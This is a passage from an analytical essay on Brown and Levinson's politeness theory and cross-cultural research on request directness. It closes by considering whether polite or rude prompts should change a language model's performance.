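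Her own reply is more convincing. She argues that speakers use honorifics strategically, and that Ide's distinction between required forms and chosen tactics doesn't hold. One example, which she takes from Fukada and Asato, is the sentence "My teacher killed my classmate". It sounds normal with the plain verb and bizarre with the honorific one, although the teacher's rank is the same in both. If honorifics followed rank as automatically as an English verb agrees with its subject, the honorific version would sound normal too. In another example, a woman speaking formally to an old acquaintance in an interview suddenly switched to a less formal style to make a criticism. On Pizziconi's reading, the switch invoked their friendship, so that she was criticizing him or her as a friend.

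Matsumoto's other main example is the greeting *doozo yoroshiku onegai shimasu*, which people say when they are introduced and which means roughly "please treat me favourably". Matsumoto took it as a direct request, and so as an imposition that still shows deference. That would be a problem for Brown and Levinson's theory, which connects deference with not imposing.

Pizziconi answers that the humble verb form in the greeting normally describes an act that benefits the listener. A student can use it to ask a teacher, "Shall I write down everyone's e-mail address for you?" It sounds odd in "Shall I write an essay?", because the essay isn't a service to the teacher. The first word, *doozo*, also tends to go with offers. "Open the window" with *doozo* means that the listener is welcome to open it, whereas with *sumimasen* ("excuse me") the same sentence is a request for a favour. Pizziconi concludes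 that the greeting mainly honours the listener as someone with the standing to grant favours, which makes it positive politeness.

Haugh (2005), in *The importance of "place" in Japanese politeness*, argues instead that the greeting fits neither kind of face as Brown and Levinson defined them, because it shows no concern for the listener's freedom and no approval of the listener's wants. He proposes that Japanese politeness rests on "place", which covers the group a person belongs to and the position that sets the person apart. For example, students often drop the polite suffix *san* from a close friend's name, which includes the friend in their own group. They should use *san* when they talk to the friend's parents, because leaving it out would ignore that the friend now belongs with the family.

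Half of this seems close to positive face, at least where that includes wanting to belong. Brown and Levinson strictly define positive face as the want that others find one's wants desirable, which doesn't obviously cover recognition of rank. Goffman's broader idea of a positive social value does cover it, and Pizziconi relies on Goffman here. So the Japanese evidence bears on the universal claim. It counts against the assumption that politeness exists to soften threats, and against the exact way Brown and Levinson divided face.

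This criticism weakens Brown and Levinson's claims about requests much less. Pizziconi notes that showing rank matters more than imposition would require evidence that Japanese speakers regularly excuse impositions as long as the person imposing respects rank, and she knows of none. Japanese speakers do soften impositions, for instance by saying "May I leave now?" when they have already decided to go. Haugh also accepts that Japanese culture has a notion of imposing on somebody's territory, and denies only that it is the main source of politeness.

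Dimitrova-Galaczi argues in *Issues in the Definition and Conceptualization of Politeness* that separating the everyday idea of politeness from the theoretical one would settle part of the debate. A Japanese speaker who picks the wrong verb ending has been impolite in the everyday sense, whether or not the sentence contains what the theory counts as a threat to face that needs softening. Fukushima and Sifianou found in *Conceptualizing politeness in Japanese and Greek* that Japanese and Greek participants had largely similar ideas of politeness, though only the Japanese mentioned honorifics.

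*Rethinking discernment* rejects the popular division of the world into "discernment cultures" in the East and "volitional" ones in the West because it captures little beyond stereotypes. Americans also follow conventions they didn't choose, such as calling a judge "Your Honor", and Japanese speakers also joke and hint.

### Chinese: the dinner invitation

A Chinese host invites a friend to dinner. The friend declines, saying it would be too much trouble, and accepts only after the host has insisted several times. In *Politeness phenomena in modern Chinese* (1990), Yueguo Gu argued that Brown and Levinson would have to treat this insistence as a threat to negative face, since it presses someone who has already said no. But he wrote that Chinese speakers see it as polite because it shows that the invitation is sincere.

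Brown and Levinson's framework can explain more of Gu's example than Gu allowed. A refusal that both people expect isn't good evidence that the guest wants to be left alone. Accepting would also leave the guest indebted to the host, which is a reason to hesitate. The host's generosity appeals to positive face. On this account, Chinese and English speakers differ in how they rank the imposition of an invitation, which the theory allows to vary between communities. The example would threaten the universal claim only if a guest who really couldn't come felt no pressure from being asked four times.

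Gu's broader point is harder to fit into the theory. He saw Chinese politeness as a set of moral expectations, including that people should lower themselves and raise others. A traditional way to ask someone's name is *guixing*, "your precious surname", and the other person leaves out "precious" in the reply. The exchange hardly threatens anyone's face, so it raises the same difficulty as the Japanese remark about Saturday.

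In his 2007 article *Politeness: Is there an East-West divide?*, Geoffrey Leech argued that individual and group values are positions on a scale, so no society is purely one or the other. His alternative is the Grand Strategy of Politeness, also set out in *Politeness: West and East*. A polite speaker places a high value on whatever belongs to the other person, including wants, qualities and opinions, or a low value on whatever belongs to the speaker. This fits both the precious surname and "Could you possibly", which places a high value on the other person's freedom to refuse. Leech's proposal supports the idea that politeness has a universal basis but does not rely on negative face, so it defends Brown and Levinson only in part. He described his own evidence as limited.

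In *Beyond politeness theory* (1994), LuMing Mao objects to Brown and Levinson's account of face. Chinese has two words for face. As Lim Beng Soon summarizes Mao, *mianzi* is prestige or reputation, while *lian* is the respect a group gives to someone of good moral character. Both depend on the community's judgement. Mao thought *lian* was somewhat like positive face but found nothing in *mianzi* that resembled negative face. He also criticized Brown and Levinson for turning Goffman's public face into something internal to the individual.

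Lim Beng Soon disagrees about *mianzi*, arguing that people with more prestige have a stronger right not to be imposed on, so anyone who ignores their *mianzi* also offends their negative face. This conflates wanting prestige with wanting to be left alone. Prestige may be a reason to leave someone alone, but a celebrity, for example, may want a great deal of prestige and have little desire to be left alone.

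However, Mao leaves room for both wants. He proposed that every community has competing ideals of belonging and individual autonomy, and leans towards one or the other. This is more a change of emphasis than a refutation, since a theory with adjustable values can allow for autonomy mattering more in some places than in others. The theory can't easily accommodate face that belongs to more than one person, because the only people in its formula are the speaker and the hearer. Lim Beng Soon describes one such case, the Malay notion of *air muka*, which includes the reputation of one's family as well as one's own.

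### Polish: questions that are only questions

The Polish-born linguist Anna Wierzbicka disputed the idea that questions are a naturally polite way to make requests in *Different cultures, different languages, different speech acts* (1985). English speakers invite people with questions such as "Would you like to have dinner tonight?" and even "You wouldn't like to come out for dinner, would you?" According to Lim Beng Soon's account of her argument, a Polish listener would take the equivalent as a genuine question rather than an invitation, and would find it elaborate, tentative and unconfident. Wierzbicka called the English habit "polite pessimism" and connected it with Anglo-Saxon culture.

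Her Polish hosts, rather like Gu's Chinese ones, urge a guest to have a little more. If the guest says they can't, the hosts answer with a word that means "necessarily", which could sound like an order in English.

Part of the objection fails because the theory expects speakers to have conventional forms for acknowledging an imposition but leaves those forms to each language. If Polish speakers don't use a particular question as a request, then translating "Would you like to" gives a literal question, and it fails as a request because of Polish idiom. Lim Beng Soon cites the reverse case from Ghana, where Samuel Obeng found that Akan speakers conventionally use circumlocution, which Brown and Levinson would class with unconventional hints. Akan requests otherwise behave much as the theory expects. Without softening they sound like a display of power, and with too much they sound overdone,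 or sarcastic if a superior is talking to a junior.

Wierzbicka also noticed that English speakers use question forms to be rude, as in "Why don't you shut up?" In *Politeness strategies and the attribution of intentions*, an analysis of a conventional kind of irony in Tzeltal, Brown likewise holds, from within the theory, that politeness lies in conveying a polite intention rather than in the linguistic form itself. Translating a list of polite English forms therefore doesn't produce a list of polite Polish ones, and the theory doesn't depend on its doing so.

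The rest of Wierzbicka's objection does apply to the theory, specifically to its ranking of negative politeness above positive politeness. If Polish speakers find warmth and insistence more considerate than distance, even when a lot is at stake, then the ranking reflects English preferences. Changing R for an invitation wouldn't fix this, because the theory would still predict more distance as R rises. A fair test would need heavy requests, since offering a second helping of dinner is a very small imposition in any country.

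### When different values explain too much

Several of these replies depend on letting the theory's values vary between communities, which makes it more flexible but harder to refute. If Chinese hosts insist, a defender can say that invitations impose less in China, but if the hosts were hesitant, the defender could say that invitations impose more. Such an explanation supports the theory only if the values are established independently of the behaviour they explain.

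Researchers can ask people in each community to judge how close two characters are, who has power over whom and how large a favour is, before looking at how people make the request. Holtgraves and Yang saw adjustable values as a strength because these let one model account for both similarities and differences. Separate ratings could help explain why the hearer's status affected their Korean participants more than their American ones. If the Koreans had also judged the status gap to be wider, the formula could remain unchanged. If both groups had judged the gap to be the same, Koreans would be giving power more weight, which a plain sum of D, P and R does not allow for.

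## Reading the evidence on directness in different languages

The best-known measurements of directness across languages come from the Cross-Cultural Speech Act Realization Project. Its researchers gave speakers of several languages the same everyday situations and compared the requests and apologies they wrote. Blum-Kulka edited the main volume, *Cross-Cultural Pragmatics* (1989), with Juliane House and Gabriele Kasper. Rose (1992), in *Method and scope in cross-cultural speech act research*, called the project the most ambitious speech act research up to then, but noted that it concentrated on western languages and relied on questionnaires.

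### How the project scored a request

The questionnaire was a discourse completion task, which describes a situation and leaves a space for participants to write what they would say. One situation involved a flatmate and a filthy kitchen. Others involved borrowing class notes, getting a lift home and persuading somebody to move a car.

The researchers then separated the request itself, which they called the head act, from everything around it. *Mitigating strategies and politeness in German requests* (Ackermann, 2023) illustrates the division with "Taylor, please pick up the phone. I'm busy cooking right now." The name gets Taylor's attention, the middle part is the head act, and the second sentence gives a reason. Only the head act counts towards the directness score, which runs from 1 for the most direct requests to 9 for the least direct.

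The examples below are the project's own, as reproduced in *'Polite' and 'Impolite' Requests and Apologies in British English and Uruguayan Spanish* (Márquez Reiter, 1999) and *(In)directness of Requesting in Hindi* (Kumari and Reddy, 2012).

| Point | Type of head act | Example | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Imperative | "Clean the kitchen" | Direct |
| 2 | Naming the act | "I am asking you to move the car" | Direct |
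| 3 | Naming the act, with a hedge | "I must ask you to clean the kitchen right now" | Direct |
| 4 | Statement of obligation | "Madam, you'll have to move your car" | Direct |
| 5 | Statement of a want | "I'd like to borrow your notes for a little while" | Direct |
| 6 | Suggestion | "How about cleaning up the kitchen?" | Conventionally indirect |
| 7 | Question about ability, willingness or possibility | "Can I borrow your notes?" | Conventionally indirect |
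| 8 | Strong hint | "Will you be going home now?" (the speaker wants a lift) | Hint |
| 9 | Mild hint | "You've been busy here, haven't you?" (the speaker wants the kitchen cleaned) | Hint |

"Direct" covers much more than orders here. It includes "I'd like to borrow your notes for a little while" as well as "Clean the kitchen", though few people would call the first one blunt. Márquez Reiter objects that a speaker who states a wish hasn't explicitly told the hearer to do anything. She also doubts that coders can separate strong hints from mild ones. Someone who walks into a friend's house and says "I'm so thirsty" may be hinting, or may be about to ask for a drink.

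Márquez Reiter's most consequential objection concerns the Spanish question *¿Me prestas los apuntes?*, literally "Do you lend me the notes?" The project counted it as conventionally indirect. She points out that it mentions neither the hearer's ability nor any other condition for helping, and that its verb is unambiguous. If coders reclassified such questions as direct, Argentinian Spanish would look more direct even though the speakers' responses were the same.

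### What the five languages had in common

The main comparison of requests covered Hebrew, Canadian French, Argentinian Spanish, Australian English and German. Speakers generally favoured conventional indirectness, but how often they used other strategies varied by language. Argentinians were the most direct, but Méndez Vallejo (2013), in *Conversational and Prosodic Patterns in Spanish Requests*, notes that they still used conventional indirectness more than any other strategy. According to the blog post *request strategies across languages* (2013), conventional indirectness made up over half of the requests in both Argentinian Spanish and Hebrew, and a much larger share in Australian English.

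CARLA, a language-teaching centre at the University of Minnesota, summarises the project's 1984 report in *Australian English Requests*. In that summary, conventional indirectness and hints together account for 90% of requests in Australian English, which leaves about one in ten for all five direct types. Hebrew and Canadian French fell between the Australian and Argentinian extremes. Ackermann reports that "Can you" was the most common way to ask in German.

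The idea of a "direct language" therefore rests on differences in a minority of requests. Argentinians in the project used imperatives or statements like "I need your notes" more often than Australians did, but most of their requests were still phrased like "Can you lend me your notes?" The Argentinian result is also the least secure. Márquez Reiter notes that the sample was small and that the researchers wanted a larger one to confirm the result.

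Habit, rather than consideration for others, can explain the Australian result. CARLA describes Australian requests as highly routinized, with most using "could you", "would you" or "would you mind", and adds that Australians weren't necessarily more polite than others. When people use a phrase for almost every request, a hearer can't infer much from it about how carefully the speaker chose it.

### Softening outside the main request

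Counting head acts also misses many of the ways speakers soften a request. Ackermann collected 1,006 requests through an online questionnaire completed by 578 German speakers from Germany, Switzerland and Austria. She compared a situation that imposed little with one that imposed more, keeping power and distance the same. When the favour was bigger, people were more polite because they added tentative words and verb forms and gave several reasons for asking, rather than because they used a different type of head act.

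Counting only imperatives and "can you" questions could make it seem that German speakers take no more trouble over a large favour than over a small one. The project's researchers also recorded softeners, and found particularly many in German requests. They found no strict relationship between how direct a head act was and how much softening accompanied it, so a language's position on the nine-point scale doesn't show how much its speakers soften their requests.

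A softener's effect can depend on the request. *Bitte* ("please") softens a German imperative, but it may make an awkward request that already uses "can you" less polite, because it removes the pretence that the speaker was only asking a question. Ackermann concludes that neither *bitte* nor "please" is polite in every context.

### How much the situation matters

A single figure for a language is an average over the situations the researchers included. Suppose that speakers of some language use direct forms in 60% of requests to friends and 10% of requests to strangers. Their average would be 47.5% on a questionnaire with three requests to friends and one to a stranger, but 22.5% on a questionnaire with one request to a friend and three to strangers. The project avoided this problem in its own comparisons by using the same situations for all its languages, but the problem can easily arise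 when comparing percentages from different studies.

Real speakers vary this much. In role plays that Ibsen conducted at the brewer Carlsberg, almost half of the British speakers used an imperative in one situation, as in "Put your luggage on the trolley!" A reader who saw only that situation would be unlikely to guess that English has a reputation for indirect requests.

Variation of this kind makes it hard to predict a prompt's effect from its language. The generalization that English speakers are indirect, for example, poorly describes nearly half the British speakers in that role play.

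### Directness and politeness in the ratings

None of these counts measures how people judge direct requests. Blum-Kulka's Hebrew and English raters scored directness and politeness separately, and they found conventional forms such as "can you" more polite than either hints or direct requests.

Hebrew is the most instructive case because its speakers openly value directness. Blum-Kulka draws on Tamar Katriel's ethnographic work on *dugri* speech, which Israelis associate with sincerity, naturalness and solidarity. Speaking this way allows a person to set face concerns aside deliberately. Brown and Levinson had already allowed for such a norm, writing that sincere disapproval threatens face less where people value sincerity.

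This supports the limited prediction that an Israeli hearer may take frank criticism better than an American hearer would, but not that an Israeli hearer welcomes rudeness. "Your second paragraph makes no sense" is a sincere opinion that could help the writer. "You useless idiot, fix the second paragraph" adds contempt, which no norm of sincerity requires.

The project's scale can't distinguish these cases either. "Clean the kitchen, love" and "Clean the kitchen, you pig" have the same head act and would both score 1. A high share of direct requests in a language might consist of affectionate, hurried, respectful or insulting imperatives. To conclude from frequent imperatives that rude requests work well in a language, one would have to show that hearers accept imperatives, accept insults, and help more when insulted. The project's counts don't establish any of the three.

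Leimkuhler also treated directness and politeness as different things in a study of Spanish requests. Native speakers and learners of Spanish rated 25 ways of ordering a drink in a café separately for directness, politeness and acceptability. The acceptability rating is useful because a customer can order a coffee quite directly without being especially polite and without annoying anyone.

### Polish and Russian

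Linguists have often described Polish and Russian as languages in which direct requests play a central role. Ogiermann (2009), in *Politeness and in-directness across cultures*, compared both with English and German. She used a discourse completion task with a scenario common in earlier studies, so that she could compare her results with theirs.

Speakers of all four languages largely agreed on conventional indirectness in that scenario. This counts against the claim, which Wierzbicka had made about Polish, that questions in the Slavic languages have only a restricted use as requests. Polish and Russian speakers evidently can use a question to ask for something when the situation suits it. The languages differed in which grammatical and lexical devices speakers preferred for softening the request to reduce the threat to face.

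A single scenario can't show how often Poles or Russians use imperatives in general. They might use far more at home, for example, and this scenario was set elsewhere. But it does show that a preference for direct requests isn't a fixed property of either language, and it gives a translator reason to consider more than whether to use an imperative or a question.

Small details of wording and intonation affect how polite a Russian request sounds. *Conventionalized Politeness in Russian Requests* reports an experiment in which ten women and five men from Moscow ranked 14 Russian requests by politeness, ranging from typical questions to typical imperatives. In questions about the hearer's ability to do something, negative and interrogative particles conveyed deference. The raters also responded to intonation and to verb aspect, which roughly distinguishes ongoing from completed actions. English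 has no close equivalent of some of these choices, so a word-for-word Russian version of "Can you help me?" could be suitably direct but still convey the wrong degree of deference.

### Spanish in Europe and Latin America

Researchers who test language models sometimes rely on claims about how Spanish speakers make requests. Good comparisons exist, but they concern particular varieties of Spanish, and whether a variety seems direct or tentative can depend on which other variety it is compared with.

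Whether Uruguayans seem direct depends on whom they are compared with. Márquez Reiter had university students in Britain and Uruguay act out twelve situations involving requests and apologies. The British students' requests were more indirect, more tentative and more heavily softened. In *A contrastive study of conventional indirectness in Spanish*, she compared Uruguayans with speakers from Spain and found the Uruguayans more tentative. They added more explanations around their requests and more softeners within them. In both varieties of Spanish, people became more indirect as social distance increased.

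The Uruguayan results also lend some support to the project's small Argentinian sample. Márquez Reiter notes that the Spanish of Montevideo and that of Buenos Aires are so similar that their speakers find them hard to tell apart. In both studies, speakers from this region made requests that were less indirect than those of the English speakers in the comparison.

Other comparisons also found Spaniards to be relatively direct. According to Méndez Vallejo's review, María Elena Placencia found in 1998 that people in Madrid made more abrupt requests in shops and other service encounters than people in Quito, Ecuador. The Ecuadorians used direct requests too, but added more polite formulas and terms of address. In 1995, Delgado gave questionnaires to 30 people from Pasto in southern Colombia, 30 from Spain and 30 from Long Island, New York. The Spaniards were the most direct and the least formal.

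Directness also varies within Latin American Spanish. Escamilla and colleagues studied real conversations in Barranquilla, on Colombia's Caribbean coast, and found few softeners or diminutives. People there understood one another well, though speakers of other dialects might find the style rude. Méndez Vallejo considers her data from Bucaramanga, in the Colombian Andes, closer to data from Pasto than to data from Barranquilla. A comparison between Colombia and Spain may therefore hide differences between Colombian cities.

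In Méndez Vallejo's study, ten female students acted out four requests to people of equal standing: asking a stranger for a lift, a classmate for notes, a roommate to clean the bathroom and a friend for directions. Of the 94 head acts, 49% were direct, 44% conventionally indirect and 7% hints. Méndez Vallejo warns that this overall split is misleading because the strategies varied with the situation. Her abstract names conventional indirectness as the most common strategy, although direct requests were slightly more common in her data.

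The students' English instructor played all four roles: the stranger, the classmate, the roommate and the friend. The students had to pretend that someone with authority over them was an equal, which may have made some of them more careful than they would be with a real roommate.

Flores-Salgado and Castineira-Benitez (2018), in *The use of politeness in WhatsApp discourse and move 'requests'*, analysed 82 real messages from Mexico in which 60 Spanish speakers made requests. Conventional indirectness was the most common strategy, even though people tend to think of WhatsApp as quick and informal. The sample came from two groups, so it can't represent Mexican Spanish as a whole. But the finding agrees with earlier role plays by César Félix-Brasdefer, in which Mexicans were more likely to use conventional indirectness with superiors and strangers, and direct requests with people they knew well.

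### Hindi: direct and respectful

Hindi presents a different problem, because a speaker can show respect through the verb form of an imperative. "Give" can be *de*, *do* or *dijiye*. Kumari and Reddy explain that people use *de* only with younger friends or siblings, and that it sounds like a demand. *Dijiye* is an everyday honorific, so *mummy, paise dijiye* ("Mother, give money") is respectful even though it is as direct as the project's scale allows.

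Kumari and Reddy gave a questionnaire to about 160 Hindi speakers at a university in Delhi. Participants wrote how they would ask friends and relatives for money, and how they would ask a stranger reading in a queue to move forward. The table gives the average share of each type of answer. The third column adds together the five direct types. The published figures don't add up to 100%.

| Hearer and request | Imperatives | All direct forms | Conventionally indirect | Hints | Wouldn't ask |
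|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friends, for money | 27% | 43% | 29% | 6% | 13% |
| Family, for money | 31% | 59% | 20% | 5% | 5% |
| Strangers, to move up | 69% | 73% | 16% | 6% | 1% |

The Hindi figures don't show the separate effects of social distance and imposition, because both changed together. Speakers used more imperatives with strangers than with friends, which seems to contradict Brown and Levinson, but the strangers received a much smaller request. Moving forward in a queue takes a second and benefits the person who does it, while lending money is a real cost. The figures do show that the share of imperatives in one language can range from about a quarter to more than two thirds within a short questionnaire.

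Honorifics probably explain much of the rest. Participants used imperatives about as often with older people as with younger ones. Yet when Kumari and Reddy asked participants how polite they would be, the most common answer was "very polite" for parents and older strangers and "casual" for younger siblings. If the type of head act is the same for both, the difference in politeness must come from something else, most likely the verb ending. Kumari and Reddy conclude this too, but they didn't tabulate honorific forms by age group.

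Participants also ranked the politeness of nine ways to ask a friend of the same age and gender for money, all without honorifics. Without honorifics to show respect, the imperative did badly, and 42% of participants ranked it least polite. A question like "Can you lend me some money?" did best, and 39% ranked it most polite. Mild hints came third from the bottom, which fits Blum-Kulka's finding that the most indirect request isn't the most polite. Participants agreed much less about the other forms, and no more than 21% gave any of these forms the same rank.

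The imperative was the most common request in the questionnaire and the least polite in the ranking. Both can be true because the two parts of the study tested different imperatives, one with the honorific available and one without. An English speaker who hears that "Hindi speakers often use imperatives" and translates a curt English order with *de* would say something that most of these participants probably wouldn't say to a stranger.

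### What questionnaires measure and what they miss

A discourse completion task measures what people believe they would say, or think they ought to say, when they have time to consider it. Kumari and Reddy acknowledge this limitation in their own study but argue that the answers still capture the standard ways to make requests in Hindi. The task is a sensible way to find out, for example, which forms educated speakers recognize as suitable for asking a professor for an extension.

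The method also lets the researcher present everybody with the same situation and change one factor while keeping the others fixed, as Ackermann did with imposition. Recordings of ordinary life rarely allow this, because two strangers in different countries are unlikely to ask for exactly the same favour.

A written answer to a questionnaire usually contains one turn, while real requests often take several. In one of Márquez Reiter's British role plays, someone asks another person to type some letters. The other person agrees, asks how many there are and, on hearing there are eight, says they might not be done until the evening. The first person insists the letters are urgent, and they settle on five o'clock. A questionnaire would probably have recorded the opening request and missed the bargaining, in which most of the imposition became clear.

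Her role plays left people free to negotiate in this way, and other researchers can repeat them, but the participants didn't actually need any letters typed. Written answers also lose intonation, which can make the same words sound deferential or hostile. That loss matters less for predicting how people respond to typed requests than for research on conversation.

Recordings avoid some of these problems. In *Universals and cultural diversity in the expression of gratitude*, Floyd, Rossi and colleagues (2018) used video of everyday life in eight languages: English, Italian, Polish, Russian, Lao, Cha'palaa from Ecuador, Murrinhpatha from northern Australia and Siwu from Ghana. They left cameras running in homes and villages and collected 1,597 requests and the responses to them. Of the 1,057 requests that got an immediate, clear response, people complied with 928 and refused 129.

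The researchers then checked whether the requester expressed thanks. Even when they counted "sweet", "good job" or a nod as well as "thank you", they found thanks after only 51 of the 928 successful requests (5.5%). English speakers had the highest rate, at 18 out of 124 (14.5%), and Italian speakers were close behind. Cha'palaa speakers didn't express thanks after any of their 96 successful requests, and their language has no conventional way to do so. The rates for Polish and Russian were not statistically different from the very low rate for Siwu.

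English speakers teach their children to say "thank you" and may find it rude when someone doesn't, but in these recordings they skipped it about six times out of seven. Anyone relying on what they say about good manners would badly overestimate how often they thank their families for passing the salt. In Lao or Siwu, by contrast, thanking someone for such a small thing can seem bizarre.

Rossi, Dingemanse and colleagues (2023), in *Shared cross-cultural principles underlie human prosocial behavior at the smallest scale*, examined requests for help in the same eight languages. They counted 1,100 in just over 41 hours of video of more than 350 people, or about one every two and a quarter minutes. Some were made without words, since visibly struggling to reach a knife can be enough to get someone to pass it.

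| Language | Time recorded | Requests for help | Average time between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 8 h 21 min | 163 | 3 min 4 s |
| Polish | 7 h 42 min | 173 | 2 min 40 s |
| Russian | 3 h 17 min | 144 | 1 min 22 s |
| Italian | 3 h 25 min | 157 | 1 min 19 s |

Rossi and colleagues found that the differences in this table came from what people were doing rather than the language they spoke. People cooking or repairing something together asked for help every 1.7 minutes on average, compared with every 7.7 minutes when they were just talking. The recordings contained different mixtures of these activities, so the table doesn't show that English speakers are reserved or that Italians are demanding.

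The outcomes were similar across languages too. Of the requests that people didn't pursue further, 752 succeeded, 90 were refused and 108 got no response. The clearest exception was Murrinhpatha, whose speakers ignored requests more often than average. English and Italian speakers were more likely to agree aloud before helping, whereas in most of the languages people usually just helped. In Radboud University's announcement of the results, one of the researchers recommended being "more careful with claims that emphasise cultural differences".

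These recordings don't refute the questionnaires. The recorded requests were between relatives, friends and neighbours, and most were tiny. Brown and Levinson would expect little softening and not much ceremony afterwards, because distance and imposition were both low. The questionnaires included strangers and bigger favours, where differences between communities can show more easily. Floyd, Rossi and their colleagues also didn't report, in these comparisons, what share of requests in each language were imperatives, so their counts can't confirm or correct the project's figures for directness.

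The recordings show that a difference in wording doesn't necessarily change how much people help. In the Polish community, people kept passing plates even though someone who passed one might not be thanked.

### Making a claim about a named language

A careful claim about directness includes who the speakers were, what they were asking for and from whom, how the researchers collected the requests, which other group they used for comparison, and whether the result concerns what people said or how they judged it. Some familiar generalizations look rather different with these details added.

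| Common generalization | A claim that the evidence supports |
|---|---|
| Hebrew speakers welcome bluntness | Hebrew speakers made direct requests more often than Australian English speakers in the project's questionnaire, but Hebrew raters judged direct requests impolite |
| Germans don't bother with politeness | German speakers in an online questionnaire added tentative wording and reasons when they asked for a bigger favour |
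| Poles and Russians give orders | In one common questionnaire scenario, Polish and Russian speakers largely agreed with English and German speakers on conventional indirectness |
| Spanish is a direct language | Uruguayans made less tentative requests than the British and more tentative ones than speakers from Spain |
| Hindi speakers are blunt with strangers | Hindi speakers at a Delhi university mostly wrote imperatives when asking a stranger to move up a queue, and Hindi imperatives can carry honorifics |

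A claim about directness should also give the date of its evidence. The project published its first results in 1984, and the people who filled in its questionnaires as young adults are now around retirement age. Inoue's surveys in Okazaki showed that habits of politeness can change within a few decades, so we need newer evidence before applying descriptions of Hebrew or Argentinian requests from the 1980s to how people write today.

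## Turning the theory into a prediction about a model

To predict that a model will answer fewer questions correctly when users are rude to it, we have to assume that rudeness makes hearers worse at their task, which isn't part of Brown and Levinson's theory. Psychologists have found fairly strong evidence for this in people, but they tested insults and scolding rather than the absence of "please".

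### What rudeness does to people at work

*Does Rudeness Really Matter?* (Porath and Erez, 2007) reports three experiments with students on management courses. Each student had ten minutes to solve ten anagrams and five minutes to list uses for a brick.

In the first experiment, an accomplice arrived late and the experimenter sent him away. The experimenter then complained to some students that undergraduates at their university were always late and unprofessional. In the second, students went to the wrong room because they had missed a small sign on the door. The woman inside either gave them directions or began with "Can't you read?" and scolded them for disturbing a busy professor. In the third, students only imagined the rude or neutral version of one of these scenes and wrote a story about it.

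| Source of the rudeness | Students | Anagrams solved, neutral | Anagrams solved, rude | Uses for a brick, neutral | Uses for a brick, rude |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experimenter insults the university's students | 98 | 5.0 | 3.8 | 11.8 | 8.5 |
| Stranger scolds the student | 82 | 5.2 | 3.2 | 11.0 | 7.0 |
| Student imagines a rude scene | 98 | 6.0 | 4.5 | 10.5 | 8.4 |

The students also became less helpful. When the experimenter in the first study knocked over a jar of pencils, 90% of the neutral group helped pick them up, but only 36% of those who had heard the insult did. In the second study, the experimenter, who had done nothing to offend the students, dropped some books, and 73% of the neutral group helped, against 24% of those the professor had scolded.

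Why the students did worse is less clear. The insult in the first experiment put them in a worse mood, but mood didn't account for their lower scores, and rudeness had no measurable effect on mood in the other two experiments. Students whom the professor had scolded reported more desire for revenge, but that didn't account for their scores either. In the third experiment, students memorized 15 word pairs at the start. Those who imagined rudeness later recalled 11.0 pairs on average, against 13.1 in the neutral group, and this difference statistically explained much of the drop on the other tasks. Porath and Erez suggest that people keep thinking about a rude incident and have less attention left for their work. However, the recall test came last, so students who had stopped trying would have shown the same pattern. In *Overlooked but not untouched*, a follow-up by the same researchers, people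 who only witnessed rudeness also did worse, and this time negative feelings did account for it.

Riskin, Erez and colleagues (2015), in *The Impact of Rudeness on Medical Team Performance*, studied rudeness in newborn intensive care with 24 teams from four Israeli hospitals. Each team, made up of one doctor and two nurses, treated a mannequin that simulated a premature baby in rapid decline. A supposed American expert, whose remarks were recordings, told some of the teams that he was "not impressed with the quality of medicine in Israel" and later that staff like those he had observed there "wouldn't last a week" in his department. Judges who didn't know which teams had been insulted scored the teams' performance from 1 to 5. The insulted teams averaged 2.6 for diagnosis and 2.8 for procedures, compared with 3.2 and 3.3 for the others.

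Rudeness accounted for about 12% of the variation in these scores. Members of the insulted teams shared less information, which went with poorer diagnoses, and asked each other for help less often, which went with poorer procedures. Contempt evidently affected these teams despite Israelis' regard for straight talk. We can't tell whether that regard reduced the effect without teams from another country.

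Other medical simulations also found worse performance after rudeness, though not on every measure. *Kindness Isn't Just about Being Nice* describes an experiment by Katz and colleagues in which trainee anaesthetists watched a surgeon be either polite or rude to the nurses. The simulated patient then bled internally, and 91% of the trainees with the polite surgeon handled it adequately, compared with 64% of those with the rude one. *Interventions to Address Clinical Incivility in Nursing* reviews a trial with 58 nurses that found no significant difference in overall resuscitation, teamwork or cognitive scores. But 66% of the teams exposed to rudeness made a major error in giving shocks, while none of the other teams did.

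So the premise about hearers is well supported for contempt but not for bluntness, because all these experiments compared rude treatment with neutral or polite treatment by the same person. None compared "Solve these anagrams" with "Could you solve these anagrams?"

### The formula with a model as the hearer

When a user asks a model to explain a paragraph, the user is the speaker and the model is the hearer. The model's power over the user is as low as it can be, because the model has no plans of its own to impose. The imposition is also tiny, because the request doesn't take five minutes out of the model's day, as it would a colleague's.

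Distance is harder to score. Someone who uses a model every day might score distance at 2 on the invented scale from earlier, which makes the total 2 + 1 + 1 = 4 and predicts a bald "Explain this". A newcomer who sees the model as a complete stranger might score distance at 5, which makes the total 7 and predicts some friendliness, but still not "could you possibly".

Most users do write baldly. *How To Do Things With Prompts* (2026) found politeness and similar social markers in 16.2% of the 2023 prompts that told a chatbot to do something, and in 10.9% of those from 2025. This evidence is about speakers, and it fits the theory reasonably well.

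It also means the theory gives no reason to expect that "please" will improve the answer. If the hearer expects a bald request, leaving out the softening causes no offence, so adding it has nothing to repair. Combined with the experiments on people, the theory predicts that polite and blunt prompts will do equally well and that insults will do worse. A tester who finds that polite prompts do better than plain instructions on easy questions hasn't confirmed the theory, and should first check whether the polite prompts were clearer.

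All of this treats the model as a hearer with face, which is one choice among several. If the model is a tool with no face, the formula gives no number, rather than a low one, and the theory doesn't predict any effect from an insult.

If we grant that the assistant has face, the size of the request matters. Asking for a large program to be rewritten might count as a heavy imposition, and asking for something the model tends to refuse might count as a heavier one. The model's ability to refuse would also give it a little power over the user. Politeness should then make more difference in long or unwelcome jobs than in a quiz. This prediction needs another premise that isn't in the theory, which is that hearers do worse work the further a request falls short of the softening they expected.

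A third option is to treat the model only as a predictor of what people with face would write. Distance, power and imposition then apply to the people in whatever kind of text the prompt resembles.

| Who asks whom | D | P | R | W | Expected form |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A regular user asks an assistant with face to explain a paragraph | 2 | 1 | 1 | 4 | Bald on record |
| The same user asks it to rewrite a large program | 2 | 1 | 5 | 8 | Positive politeness |
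| A teacher sets her class a test question | 2 | 1 | 1 | 4 | Bald on record |
| A newcomer asks strangers on a forum for help | 5 | 3 | 2 | 10 | Negative politeness |

A multiple-choice question resembles an exam paper, where phrases like "could you kindly" don't appear. A long account of a broken computer resembles a forum post, where people might well have given worse replies to a curt demand. The same model could therefore respond to courtesy in one format but not in the other. Researchers using this version of the prediction have to specify the kind of text before running the test, because otherwise they could find a genre to fit any result.

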